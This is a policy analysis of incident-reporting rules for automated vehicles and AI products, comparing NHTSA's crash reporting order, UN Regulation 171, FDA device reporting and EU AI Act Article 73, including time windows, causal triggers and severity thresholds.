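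The UN regulation does have a five-second window, as the Alliance says, but the five seconds can start later than they would under the General Order, because the regulation counts a system as "on" even when it is on stand-by and not controlling anything. Suppose a driver steers around a pothole, the lane-centring suspends itself, and the car hits a barrier 20 seconds later with the system still on stand-by. The European carmaker must report the crash because the system was "on" when it happened, regardless of the five-second window. Under the General Order, the system stopped being engaged when it stopped steering, and the crash must be reported only because the window is 30 seconds long. If NHTSA adopted the five-second window and kept its own definition of "engaged", the crash would no longer have to be reported in the United States, though it would in Europe.

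The difference would matter in practice because carmakers design handoffs differently. NHTSA's testers found that Autosteer deactivated when the driver steered against it, while the other Level 2 systems they tried paused and then resumed on their own. Under the UN definitions, a system that pauses this way could count as "on" throughout.

The European text is also a poor model for drafting. It defines a safety-critical occurrence as one in which the system is on "at the time of a collision event". Under a literal reading, a crash two seconds after the system was switched off would not count, so the five-second extension adds nothing. The drafters can hardly have intended this, and a regulator would presumably ignore the literal reading. But the wording suggests that nobody had examined the window very closely, which weakens the case for treating five seconds as an expert judgment.

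The Alliance asked for a five-second window for both ADS and Level 2 systems, but UN Regulation 171 covers only Level 2 and so doesn't apply to driverless vehicles.

The strongest objection is that Europe and the United States can reasonably choose different windows because European authorities have other sources of information. A European authority examines a Level 2 system before anyone can buy it. After a crash, the manufacturer has to investigate whether the system was involved and, if it was a likely cause, tell the authority what it intends to do about it. The American government does not approve these systems in advance, so NHTSA depends more on crash reports.

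Harmonisation would still have some value, since a carmaker could run one test for both markets, but it would save less than it might seem. The Alliance's main complaint about cost is that companies must check every crash they hear of to see whether it qualifies, and it put the number of injury, death and damage claims and notices at about 18,000 a year between 2018 and 2022. With a five-second window, companies would file fewer reports but would still have to check just as many crashes.

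### NHTSA's case for 30 seconds

NHTSA gave the time a handoff takes as one reason for keeping the 30-second window. That is a good reason to reject a five-second window, but it does not justify 30 seconds in particular. Drivers usually respond within two or three seconds and resolve most dangerous approaches within five to ten. Only the simulator work on steady steering points to about 30 seconds, and NHTSA did not cite it.

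Mode confusion, which NHTSA also cited, has no natural time limit. Accidental Autosteer cancellations are a clear example. Most of the crashes NHTSA studied in detail came within five seconds of the cancellation, because a car that no one is steering soon leaves the road. None of the 111 was fatal. The confusion could last longer when the driver wrongly believes the car will slow down for traffic, since they may not find out until there is traffic, which could be a minute later. How often this leads to a crash is unknown.

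The argument that a new window would make trends hard to compare is the weakest on its own. NHTSA made larger changes in 2025, when it added a damage threshold and dropped several kinds of report, and it accepted the break in its data. A stronger argument for the longer window is that analysts can shorten it later if the reports state when the system disengaged. They could discard crashes that happened more than five seconds after a handoff, but they could not recover those crashes if NHTSA had never collected them.

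A similar dispute has arisen over Tesla's own statistics. Tesla applied its five-second count to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in a safety report in November 2025, explaining that this accounted for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. Koopman, a critic of the company's safety claims, objected in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that drivers can take much longer than five seconds in an unexpected emergency, and that the 30-second window would probably reveal more crashes to which the system may have contributed. He is probably right that there would be more, but some of the extra crashes would have nothing to do with the system, and he does not estimate what share.

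NHTSA said it would keep considering the length of the window as it turns the order into a regulation, and it asked for more data and research.

### Counting the handoffs themselves

A regulator could avoid choosing a window length by counting handoffs whether or not a crash follows. UN Regulation 171 partly does this by requiring manufacturers to report, at least once a year, how many times their systems deactivated themselves and whether the cause was a detected failure, a situation beyond the system's limits or something else. They must also report how often a car went into its emergency response because the driver had stopped responding. Manufacturers report the distance driven too, so the authority can calculate a rate, which NHTSA cannot do with crash reports.

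This count would reveal a system that often gives up control without warning, long before there were enough crashes to show a pattern. But it would miss a system that keeps control when it should give it up, because it leaves out takeovers by the driver. Wang and Zhou's recordings suggest that drivers initiate many of the takeovers that matter.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has long required companies testing self-driving cars to file yearly disengagement reports. These list the miles driven and the occasions when the technology failed or the safety driver had to take over immediately for safety.

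The phrase "for safety's sake" makes the number of reported disengagements depend on a company's instructions to its safety drivers. A company that tells them to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, though the second company may well be more dangerous. A company can also lower its rate by testing on quiet suburban roads. Yet journalists and investors have often used the figures to rank companies, which rewards companies for telling safety drivers to wait. In 2025 the department proposed rules that put more weight on specific events, such as system failures, hard braking and vehicles that become stuck in the road. These events are easier to define, and a company cannot reduce them simply by telling safety drivers to hold back.

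Ordinary Level 2 cars present a further problem because they produce so many handoffs, most of them routine. Wang and Zhou set aside 62% of their recorded takeovers, mostly because the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop. NHTSA would learn very little from a count that included every driver who switched the system off to take an exit, and excluding those drivers would require somebody to judge each handoff. A crash after a handoff is much rarer and easier to identify, so the length of the window still matters.

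### A model of the window's length

A simple model shows what the best window length depends on. Its numbers are invented, though a few can be roughly checked against real figures.

Suppose handoffs cause 100 reportable crashes a year, and the delay between handoff and crash follows an exponential distribution with an average of ten seconds. Crashes are then most likely immediately after the handoff and become steadily rarer, and a window of w seconds captures a fraction 1 − e^(−w/10) of them.

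The window will also produce reports of crashes unrelated to the handoff. Suppose that drivers take control from the automated system 100 million times a year, then travel at 60 miles an hour and have one reportable crash per million miles for unrelated reasons. Each second of the window then covers about 1.67 million miles of driving, which adds about 1.67 unrelated crashes a year.

With these numbers, a five-second window captures 39 of the 100 handoff crashes and eight coincidental ones. A 30-second window captures 95 and 50.

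The best length depends on what each extra second adds. Lengthening the window from five seconds to six captures almost six more handoff crashes and fewer than two coincidental ones, so the extra second is worthwhile. Lengthening it from 30 to 31 adds about half a handoff crash and the same number of coincidental ones as before. If missing an incident is as bad as receiving a coincidental report, NHTSA should stop where an extra second adds equal numbers of each, at about 18 seconds. If missing an incident is k times as bad, the best length is 10 × ln(6k) seconds, or about 34 seconds for k = 5.

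We can also use the formula to find how bad a missed incident must be, relative to a coincidental report, to justify a given window. Thirty seconds is the right length if a missed incident is a little over three times as bad as a coincidental report, and five seconds is right only if it is about a quarter as bad. The five-second ratio seems implausible, because a coincidental report takes a company about two hours to file.

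The weakest assumption is the average delay of ten seconds. Of NHTSA's 55 accidental-override crashes, 43 happened within five seconds. If those crashes followed the same kind of curve, their average delay would be about 3.3 seconds. The average might be longer for crashes that follow a loss of attention or a slow recovery like that of the Leeds drivers. The table changes only the delay.

| Average delay from handoff to crash | Handoff crashes captured in 5 s | Captured in 30 s | Best length if errors cost the same | Best length if a miss costs five times as much |
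|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 seconds | 78 of 100 | nearly all | 10 s | 15 s |
| 10 seconds | 39 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 18 s | 34 s |
| 20 seconds | 22 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 22 s | 54 s |

A 5-second window is too short in every row. A 30-second window is too long in the top row, where NHTSA could halve its window and miss about one handoff crash in 100. The override crashes alone would support 10 to 15 seconds as a defensible compromise, but it would be rash to use them to set a window for every kind of crash. Nobody was steering those cars, which is close to the fastest way for a handoff to end in a crash.

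The best window length also depends on the rate of unrelated crashes. According to Koopman, Tesla puts the American average at one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere, so one per million is a fair middle value. Tesla's newer cars, driven without Full Self-Driving but with features such as automatic emergency braking, have a major collision about once every five million miles. At that rate, the 30-second window would produce only ten coincidental reports, and the best length would rise from 18 seconds to 34 even if both errors were weighted equally. But many drivers take over because they are about to leave the highway or cross a junction, where unrelated crashes are more common. With one such crash every 500,000 miles, the best length would fall to about 11 seconds.

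The best window length depends on the risk per handoff rather than the total number of handoffs. Tesla reports that its customers drove nearly two billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in 2025, so one takeover every 20 miles would produce about 100 million handoffs a year, before counting any other company's cars. If the true number is ten times higher and there are also ten times as many handoff crashes, the best length does not change.

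NHTSA could measure the delay between handoff and crash instead of assuming it. Every report would need to state how many seconds passed between the system's disengagement and the first impact, which a car with good records can supply. After a year or two, the agency could see whether crashes cluster in the first few seconds and then level off at the rate expected by chance, and set the window at about the point where they level off. In the meantime, NHTSA's staff could start with the crashes closest to a handoff and spend less time on coincidental reports. This would not work with a five-second window, because the agency would never receive reports of the later crashes that could show the window was too short.

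## Causal triggers: when the reporter must judge whether the system contributed

A time window suits a product that does its harm while it is running. Software that misses a tumour on a scan finishes its work in seconds, but the patient may fall ill a year later, long after any sensible window has closed. For products like this, regulators usually rely on a causal trigger, under which a company must report if its product contributed to the harm or might have. The United States and the European Union set different thresholds for how sure the company must be before it has to report.

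### "May have caused or contributed to"

The maker of a medical device must report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it has information that "reasonably suggests" the device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. The full rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021). The eCFR's current text, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, keeps the quoted wording and counts information "from any source".

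The FDA sets a low threshold for reporting harm from medical devices. The information that triggers a report can be an observation or opinion as well as an established fact, and it only has to suggest a possible link between the device and the harm. The device need not be the main cause, because the FDA's definition of "caused or contributed" includes being "a factor" in the harm. A company that has investigated a death and cannot tell whether its device contributed will therefore usually have to report it.

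The FDA also counts harm that results from poor design, labelling or user error, even if nothing broke. Suppose a nurse types a dose into the wrong box on an infusion pump because two boxes look alike. The pump runs as programmed, but the maker must still report any serious injury that results. This is sensible because the screen layout may lead other nurses to make the same mistake, and a single case rarely shows whether it will.

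User error matters a great deal for AI tools because a person normally has to interpret the output. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical diabetes tool that gives its result as log odds, a scale most people cannot easily convert into a probability. Doctors would often misread the result, although the algorithm was working correctly. Most of these misreadings would leave nothing to report, but Babic and colleagues seem too pessimistic in extending this to one that ends in a serious injury, because user error can make an injury reportable.

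A company may decide not to report if it has information from which a medically qualified person would reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute. That person can be a doctor, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer, including one the company employs. The company must keep the information on file, where FDA staff can read and copy it. Without such information, a reasonable suspicion that the device contributed is enough to require a report.

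Device makers must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. Babic and colleagues describe two such reports about the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff follow patients' heart monitors remotely. Both times it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, and neither patient was seriously harmed. NHTSA's crash order has no equivalent requirement.

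Under the malfunction duty, the company has to predict what its own device could do if the malfunction happened again. It is much better placed to judge this than to work out why a particular patient died, which the duty does not require and which may depend on a long medical history.

It is hard to decide when software that deals in probabilities has malfunctioned. The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the tool may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that the fault becomes visible only across a group of patients. If the tool gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated.

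### The EU AI Act's definition and deadline

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and sells it under its own name, must report these incidents. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage.

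The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "leads to" as a but-for test, under which an incident or malfunction is causal if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The Commission's examples of indirect harm all involve a human decision between the system's output and the harm, such as a doctor relying on an incorrect analysis of a scan, or an employer interviewing only the applicants that a biased system let through. The provider's duty to report therefore still applies when a person made the final decision.

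In other respects the draft is narrower than the American rule. The Commission would limit reports to cases in which people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and would exclude incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. The case of the nurse who confused two boxes on the screen might or might not be reportable, depending on whether the confusion was reasonably foreseeable. The Commission also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, so harm from a system working exactly as designed might not qualify, although the FDA expressly includes inadequate design.

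The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, requires a provider to report an incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. For a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within ten days at most. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and for certain infringements that affect people in several countries.

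Suppose a hospital tells a provider of triage software on the 1st that a patient was badly injured after the software gave a wrong score. If the provider's engineers find a bug on the 4th, the provider must report that day. If they are still looking on the 16th, it must report anyway. It may file an incomplete report and finish it later, and its duty to investigate formally begins after the report. It must also tell the authority before making any change to the system that could affect a later inquiry into the cause.

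The better reading is that the 15 days start when the provider knows of the harm and of its system's possible role in it, but the Commission's draft does not settle the point. Because a serious incident is by definition one in which the system led to the harm, the drafting lets a provider argue that it is not "aware" of a serious incident until it knows the cause. The 15 days would then never start for a provider that never reached a conclusion. The legislators cannot have intended this, because the words "in any event" would have no effect.

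The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by August 2025. The Commission published a draft in late September, but the final version had still not appeared as of last summer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

Article 73's starting date is also confusing because the Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed most duties for high-risk systems but not those in Article 73. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that only the first three sections of Chapter III were postponed. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and triage, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August 2,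 2026.

However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part. Until they apply, it is hard to see which provider could breach Article 73, so regular reporting will probably begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, the Act will cover most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A triage tool sold to a private hospital in 2026 might never be covered if its design doesn't change significantly.

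| | General Order | US medical devices | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company cannot tell whether the system played a part | Must report | Must usually report | Must report by the outer limit, on the better reading |
| User's mistake | Makes no difference | Counts as a contribution | Counts only if foreseeable, under the draft |
| Fault that harms nobody | Not reportable | Reportable if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury | Not reportable |

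### A missed tumour

Suppose a radiologist reads a chest scan with software that marks suspicious spots. The software marks nothing, the radiologist sees nothing, and the patient later dies of a lung tumour that was visible in hindsight. Under the FDA's standard, blaming the radiologist's mistake would not excuse the software's maker from reporting the death, because the blank result may have reassured the radiologist. The same would hold if the radiologist had studied the scan before switching the software on, because the software was there to catch what a human reader misses.

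The malfunction duty would be less useful here, because if the maker advertises that its software finds 90% of such tumours, missing one in ten is normal performance.

Under the European test, the answer depends on whether we compare the event with working software or with no software. If the software had worked correctly, it would have marked the tumour and the radiologist would probably have looked again, so the software's miss caused the death. If there had been no software, the radiologist would have missed the tumour anyway, so the software made no difference. The Commission's draft refers to harm that would not have occurred without the "incident or malfunction", which suggests a comparison with working software. But one of its examples is a doctor who fails to detect a condition that "otherwise would have been easily identified", which suggests a comparison with no software, and a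 provider that would rather not report will prefer that comparison.

This death would probably not be reportable under the AI Act. For AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the EU's medical device rules cover other incidents. The Commission's example of an incorrect scan analysis would often fall under this exception.

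### A triage score that delays care

Emergency triage systems are on the AI Act's high-risk list, though the same exception covers those that count as medical devices. Suppose one that is not a medical device rates a man with chest pain as low priority, and he dies of a heart attack after waiting four hours. Under the Commission's draft, this is still indirect harm, even though the system did not touch him and a nurse could have overruled it. The provider has to judge whether he would have lived if he had been seen sooner.

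A doctor may be able to judge whether the software made the difference for a single patient with classic symptoms. This test works much less well for a system that is slightly worse than the nurses it replaced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients rated as low priority die each year in a group of hospitals, and that the number rises to 130 after the hospitals adopt the software. The software is responsible for 30 deaths, but the chance that it made the difference in any one of the 130 is only 30 in 130, or 23%.

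If the records give no way to tell the 30 deaths the software caused from the other 100, a provider that reports only when the software probably caused the death will report none of them. A provider that must report whenever the software *may* have contributed should report all 130, if it hears about them. More generally, if a system multiplies the death rate by r, the chance that it caused any given death is (r − 1)/r. This is more than one half only when r is greater than two, so under the "probably caused" rule, a system that raised deaths by 90% could go unreported.

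The EU standard may not be this strict. Article 73 refers to a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, which could mean less than an even chance, and the Commission's draft is unclear about whether the harm must have been more likely than not to be avoidable. The final guidance could resolve this in a sentence. Based on the numbers, that clarification would matter most for moderate, widespread harm, which is a plausible result of AI software failure.

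The two regimes would also treat data errors differently. If a nurse entered the man's blood pressure incorrectly and the software correctly calculated his score from the wrong figure, an American device maker would have to treat this as possible user error and report it. Under the Commission's draft, a European provider could ask whether the mistake was "unexpected". Typing errors in a crowded emergency department are surely foreseeable, but the draft does not say how common a mistake has to be before the provider should have expected it.

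### Self-harm after long conversations with a chatbot

Suppose a man spends several hours a night for three months talking to a general-purpose chatbot about his loneliness, and then seriously injures himself. Neither of these rules would normally require the chatbot's maker to report the injury. The FDA's rules would not apply because the maker does not sell the chatbot as a medical device. General chatbots are not on the EU AI Act's high-risk list. The list includes emotion recognition systems, but the Act defines these as systems that use biometric data, which typed messages are not. The EU's separate duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models might apply, though they concern the model rather than the conversation.

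If lawmakers extended a causal trigger to chatbots, the but-for test would be almost impossible to apply. The man was lonely before he started, and nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot. It may have made him worse, had no effect, or kept him safe for weeks. A chatbot that agrees with everything a distressed person says might also be doing what its maker trained it to do, so the maker could say that it performed as designed and that there was no "incident" in the Commission's sense.

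A looser standard would have the opposite problem. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million adult users, and 12 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. That is 6,000 deaths a year. If the chatbot raised the risk by 5%, there would be 300 more, and the chance that it caused any given one of the 6,300 deaths would be just under 5%. A maker that took "may have contributed" literally might report them all, while one that wanted some sign of a link in each case might report a handful.

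A better trigger would use facts that the company can check. For example, the rule could require a report when the company learns that a user has died by suicide or been seriously injured by self-harm, and its logs contain a conversation from the previous 30 days in which the user discussed self-harm with the chatbot. The regulator could then read the conversations and judge whether they helped or hurt, so the company would not have to. In many of the reported cases the link would be coincidental, since people in distress are especially likely to raise the subject. The more serious drawback is the loss of privacy, because the reports would contain some of people's most personal conversations, and the regulator would need strict rules on who could see them.

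### How often the AI's part stays unknown

In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports from the FDA's public database about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25.2%) were potentially related to the AI and that 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. The AI may therefore have contributed to anywhere from a quarter to about 60% of the events.

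This uncertainty is a stronger argument against a stricter trigger than against the causal trigger, which let the reports in despite it. If makers must report mere suspicions, some reports are bound to be impossible to interpret. But if trained reviewers could not tell in a third of cases whether the AI was involved, many of those cases would probably go unreported under a rule that required companies to establish its involvement first.

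Babic and colleagues assembled a larger sample of 943 reports, filed between 2010 and 2023, that they could link to a set of 823 AI devices. Of these reports, 857 (91%) were classed as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. A rule like the AI Act's, which requires actual harm, would have collected at most the 86 reports of injury or death. Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports: a system that identifies microbes in patients' samples, and an app that reads blood glucose levels. Percentages drawn from the database therefore reflect a few products more than medical AI in general.

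*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study of 691 devices, found adverse event reports for only 36. Some of the other 655 may be very safe or little used. Others may have caused harm that nobody connected with the software.

Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises an analysis of 266 events from the same database over six years. In 82% of them the problem was in acquiring the data the AI needed, and in 11% it was in the device, including its algorithms. Patients were harmed in 16% of the events, and human factors were proportionally more common in these than technical problems. This supports the FDA's decision to count user error. If the Commission's final guidance excludes too many user errors, it could leave out a large share of the harmful cases.

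The FDA's coding system does not help isolate the AI either. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study, sorted reports by the international codes for device problems. The relevant code covers all software, whether or not it uses AI. An extra field recording whether the device's AI function was in use, and what it produced, would take a company little effort to fill in and would help classify some of the cases that Handley and colleagues could not.

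### The company as judge

The main objection to causal triggers is that the company decides whether its own product contributed. A company that concludes its product did may face lawsuits and bad publicity. Under Article 73 it must also carry out a risk assessment and take corrective action, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Reporting a crash to NHTSA has no such automatic consequences.

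The company often lacks the evidence as well. The maker of a triage tool knows how its software works but does not have the patient's records, and the hospital that has them cannot examine the software. Babic and colleagues quote one report about the glucose app in which the manufacturer had tried several times to contact the user and received no answer, and another in which the user refused to help the company find the fault.

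A low standard of suspicion partly answers this objection. If the company only has to ask whether its device may have contributed, a lack of evidence becomes a reason to report. The FDA's rules also state that a report is not necessarily an admission, which reduces the legal risk. The outer deadlines in Article 73 stop a provider from delaying its report until the investigation ends, and its right to file an incomplete report removes the usual excuse for waiting.

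There is some evidence that companies report on weak suspicion. In 2019 a patient had a heart scan analysed by HeartFlow's software, and the result was negative. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and doctors found that the result had been wrong and urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. HeartFlow reported an injury, although its investigation blamed an analyst's mistake and not the software. HeartFlow seems to have been right to report, because the FDA's definition includes user error and any device that may have been a factor, though Babic and colleagues treat the report as a misclassification and an example of over-reporting. A rule that covered only software faults would not have required the report.

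Both reports classed as deaths concerned users of the glucose app, and neither family member who called thought the device was involved. The reports were probably unnecessary, but they suggest that at least one manufacturer errs on the side of reporting.

These examples cannot show how often companies wrongly decide not to report, because researchers see only the reports that companies file. Babic and colleagues say there is very little oversight of reporting. FDA staff can inspect a company's file of unreported events, but they would have to know the file was worth inspecting and then show that the company's medical judgment was unreasonable. That is much harder than showing that a car's log contradicts its maker's account.

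Babic and colleagues want independent investigators to examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. This would make the database more accurate, but it would cause the delays that Article 73's outer limits are meant to prevent. It would be better for the company to report its suspicion quickly and for independent investigators to examine the most serious cases afterwards.

A low standard has no effect if nobody suspects the device. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a systematic review, lists failure to connect an event with a device as one reason device problems go unreported. AI probably makes this worse, because a missed tumour can look like an ordinary oversight and a delay can be blamed on a busy night. When a device may have caused a death, American hospitals must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer.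 They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report malfunctions. Doctors' offices have none of these duties. If the people treating the patient don't suspect the software, its maker will usually never have to judge whether it contributed.

### Outcomes in place of causes

A causal trigger is less objective than a time window, but it has no fixed cutoff. It would cover a driver whose car led him onto a closed road, or a patient whose cancer appears three years after a faulty scan.

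Some AI systems can have their own objective trigger, which links the system's output to a later outcome. A hospital could report every patient who died within 48 hours of receiving a low-priority score, and a radiology department could report every cancer diagnosed within a year of a scan that the software had cleared. A computer could find most of these cases in the hospital's records without anyone having to suspect the software. The reporting duty would have to fall on the hospital, because the software's maker does not have the records.

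Most of the reported incidents would be coincidental. In the triage example, the hospitals would report 130 deaths a year to the regulator, of which the software caused 30. If the regulator also knew how many patients the software had scored and how many such deaths had occurred before the hospitals adopted it, the regulator could see the increase without establishing the cause of any single death.

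## Severity thresholds: how much harm makes an event reportable

A time window or a causal test links an event to a system, but most of the events it links are too trivial to report. A severity threshold sets the minimum harm that makes an event reportable. Under its General Order, NHTSA accepts six kinds of evidence of harm.

Death is the clearest threshold. Nobody has to estimate how severe the harm was, and the company will nearly always hear about it. But deaths are too rare to reveal a defect early. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, found no fatal crashes in the reports on Level 4 vehicles that NHTSA received between July 2021 and December 2024.

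A trip to hospital for treatment serves as a proxy for injury because a carmaker cannot diagnose people, but it can find out that an ambulance took someone away. The proxy can miss injured people who go home instead, such as someone with a cracked rib.

An inflated air bag usually means a hard impact, and whether one inflated is not a matter of interpretation. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, crashes meet the air bag criterion more often than any other under the current order.

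A tow-away, which counts toward the reporting threshold only in ADS crashes, suggests that a vehicle was too damaged to drive. But as Teoh and colleagues point out, a very minor impact can disable a driverless car by breaking a sensor.

A threshold based on the cost of property damage covers crashes that hurt nobody, but someone has to estimate that cost, often before a mechanic has looked at the car.

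The last kind of evidence is who the vehicle hit. NHTSA has special rules for "vulnerable road users", meaning anyone not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, including motorcyclists, pedestrians and cyclists. If a car knocks over a cyclist and she grazes her elbow, the company must report it. Contact that causes no injury or damage is not a crash under the order, so the company need not report it.

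### The General Order before and after June 2025

NHTSA narrowed these criteria in the third amendment. The table shows when a company has to report each kind of crash if it had no more serious outcome.

| Consequence | Level 2, 2023 rule | Level 2, 2025 rule | ADS, 2023 rule | ADS, 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital trip | One day | Five days | One day | Five days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | One day | Five days | One day | Five days |
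| Air bag inflates | Five days | Five days | Five days | Five days |
| Tow truck removes a vehicle | Five days | No report | Five days | Five days |
| Damage over $1,000 | No report | No report | Monthly | Monthly |
| Damage of $1,000 or less; the car was alone or struck something | No report | No report | Monthly | Monthly |
| Damage of $1,000 or less; another vehicle struck the car | No report | No report | Monthly | No report |
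| Slight injury, no damage, no hospital trip | No report | No report | Monthly | No report |

NHTSA's order no longer makes a tow-away a reporting criterion for Level 2 vehicles. The operative paragraph restricts it to crashes involving "a subject vehicle equipped with an ADS". However, the order's definition of "notice" still lists a tow-away among the reporting criteria without that restriction, so someone who reads only the definition could think it applies to every car.

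NHTSA also narrowed the criterion for vulnerable road users. Under the 2023 wording, NHTSA counted a pedestrian as involved in a crash if someone alleged that the pedestrian had contributed to it by influencing how any of the vehicles drove. If a driverless taxi braked for a man crossing against the light and a van bumped into the taxi, the operator had to report the crash within one day, even though no vehicle touched the man. The criterion now applies only if a vehicle hits the pedestrian, and other crashes are subject to the ordinary tests for damage and injury.

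An operator must report a minor ADS crash if it can reasonably expect the damage to exceed $1,000. If it expects less, it must still report the crash when its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (2026), which represents state licensing agencies, told NHTSA that a crash had to meet both the damage and vehicle conditions, which would make the rule much narrower. The association also welcomed the tow-away criterion for ADS as an addition, though the 2023 version already had it.

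The last row of the table may be an oversight. The definition of a crash still includes an impact that injures someone without damaging anything, but the monthly criteria all require property damage. If a rider sprains her wrist when another car bumps her driverless taxi, and she doesn't see a doctor, the operator doesn't have to report it unless the impact probably also caused more than $1,000 of damage.

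### The case for collecting fewer reports

NHTSA's main argument is that minor crashes seldom help it find defects. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) say the agency kept the types of report that had most informed its safety reviews. It also wanted to reduce paperwork, and its estimate of the industry's annual burden fell by 12,111 hours, to 19,208.

The new severity thresholds can account for at most about half of that saving, and probably much less. Of the 12,111 hours saved, 5,639 came from ending whole categories of paperwork. The other 6,472 came partly from fewer duplicate reports, fewer updates and more experienced staff.

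Each report also costs little. NHTSA estimates that a report takes about $253 of a company's staff time. Most reports take one of the agency's analysts about 15 minutes to review, which costs about $27. NHTSA still expects monthly reports to cover 2,615 minor ADS crashes a year. If the new thresholds excluded that many, companies would save about $660,000, a small amount for an industry of this size. NHTSA would save about 650 hours, or a third of one analyst's working year.

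The reporting form already separates five-day reports from monthly ones, so NHTSA staff can read the serious crashes first and search the others when they suspect a pattern. This helps with a fair concern the agency might raise, that analysts' attention is more limited than their time, and an analyst who has read two hundred accounts of scratched bumpers may skim the one that matters.

The Alliance, which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to go further and stop collecting Level 2 reports altogether, along with reports of ADS crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA refused, saying that Level 2 reports had informed many investigations.

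Consumer Reports objected in 2025, with good reason, when NHTSA dropped tow-aways as a reporting trigger for Level 2 systems. A car that drifts off the road can break a wheel or end up in a ditch without inflating an air bag or hurting anyone, as typically happened when drivers cancelled Autosteer by accident. But drivers also call tow trucks for problems that have little to do with how bad a crash was, such as a flat tyre. NHTSA could have moved these crashes to monthly reports instead of dropping them. Consumer Reports (2026) supported extending the order, and its comments concentrated on redactions and on how companies learn of crashes.

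The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, mostly agrees with NHTSA about the thresholds. It told the agency that companies would have far fewer crashes to report if the criteria were closer to the point at which people usually call the police. Its complaint was that companies describe damage vaguely, since "minor damage" seems to mean a scratched bumper in some reports and a broken rear windshield in others.

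### Reading the counts across June 2025

Raw report counts from before and after the change do not isolate its effect, because they also reflect other differences. NHTSA publishes reports filed since June 16, 2025 separately from the older archive, and it now sorts them by the system that was engaged rather than the system the vehicle carried.

The older files contain many duplicates. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records on Level 4 vehicles described only 977 incidents. NHTSA ended most duplicate reporting when it raised the thresholds, so the number of records could have dropped by about 40% even if companies had kept reporting the same crashes.

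Growth in driverless fleets increases the number of reports. Those 977 incidents happened over three and a half years, or about 280 a year. NHTSA now expects 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year, about 19 times as many, despite the narrower criteria. The average understates the reporting rate by late 2024, because Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company, was driving far more miles by then. Its cars covered 20.9 million driverless miles in Phoenix in 2024, compared with 74,000 in 2020. It is almost impossible to tell from the rising total how many crashes the new thresholds exclude.

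NHTSA says the number of reports it has received for Level 2 cars under the new criteria is consistent with its estimate of 3,704 a year. That figure is hard to compare with earlier ones because the number of Level 2 cars keeps growing.

The mix of reports is slightly better, though still weak, evidence that the 2025 rule removed many trivial crashes. NHTSA expects about 52% of ADS reports to meet the five-day criteria. In the IIHS study, only 22% of the 736 crashes that the researchers kept were possibly serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. The evidence is weak because the two standards are different. Applying the 2025 criteria to each of the older reports would be a better test, but a phrase like "minor damage" doesn't show whether the repair cost $300 or $3,000.

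### When another vehicle hits the automated one

NHTSA meant the new limits to exempt low-damage crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated vehicle, but the wording also exempts those in which the automated vehicle is moving. If a driverless taxi brakes hard at 25 miles an hour because its software mistakes a plastic bag for a dog, and the car behind bumps into it and causes $700 of damage, the operator doesn't have to report the crash.

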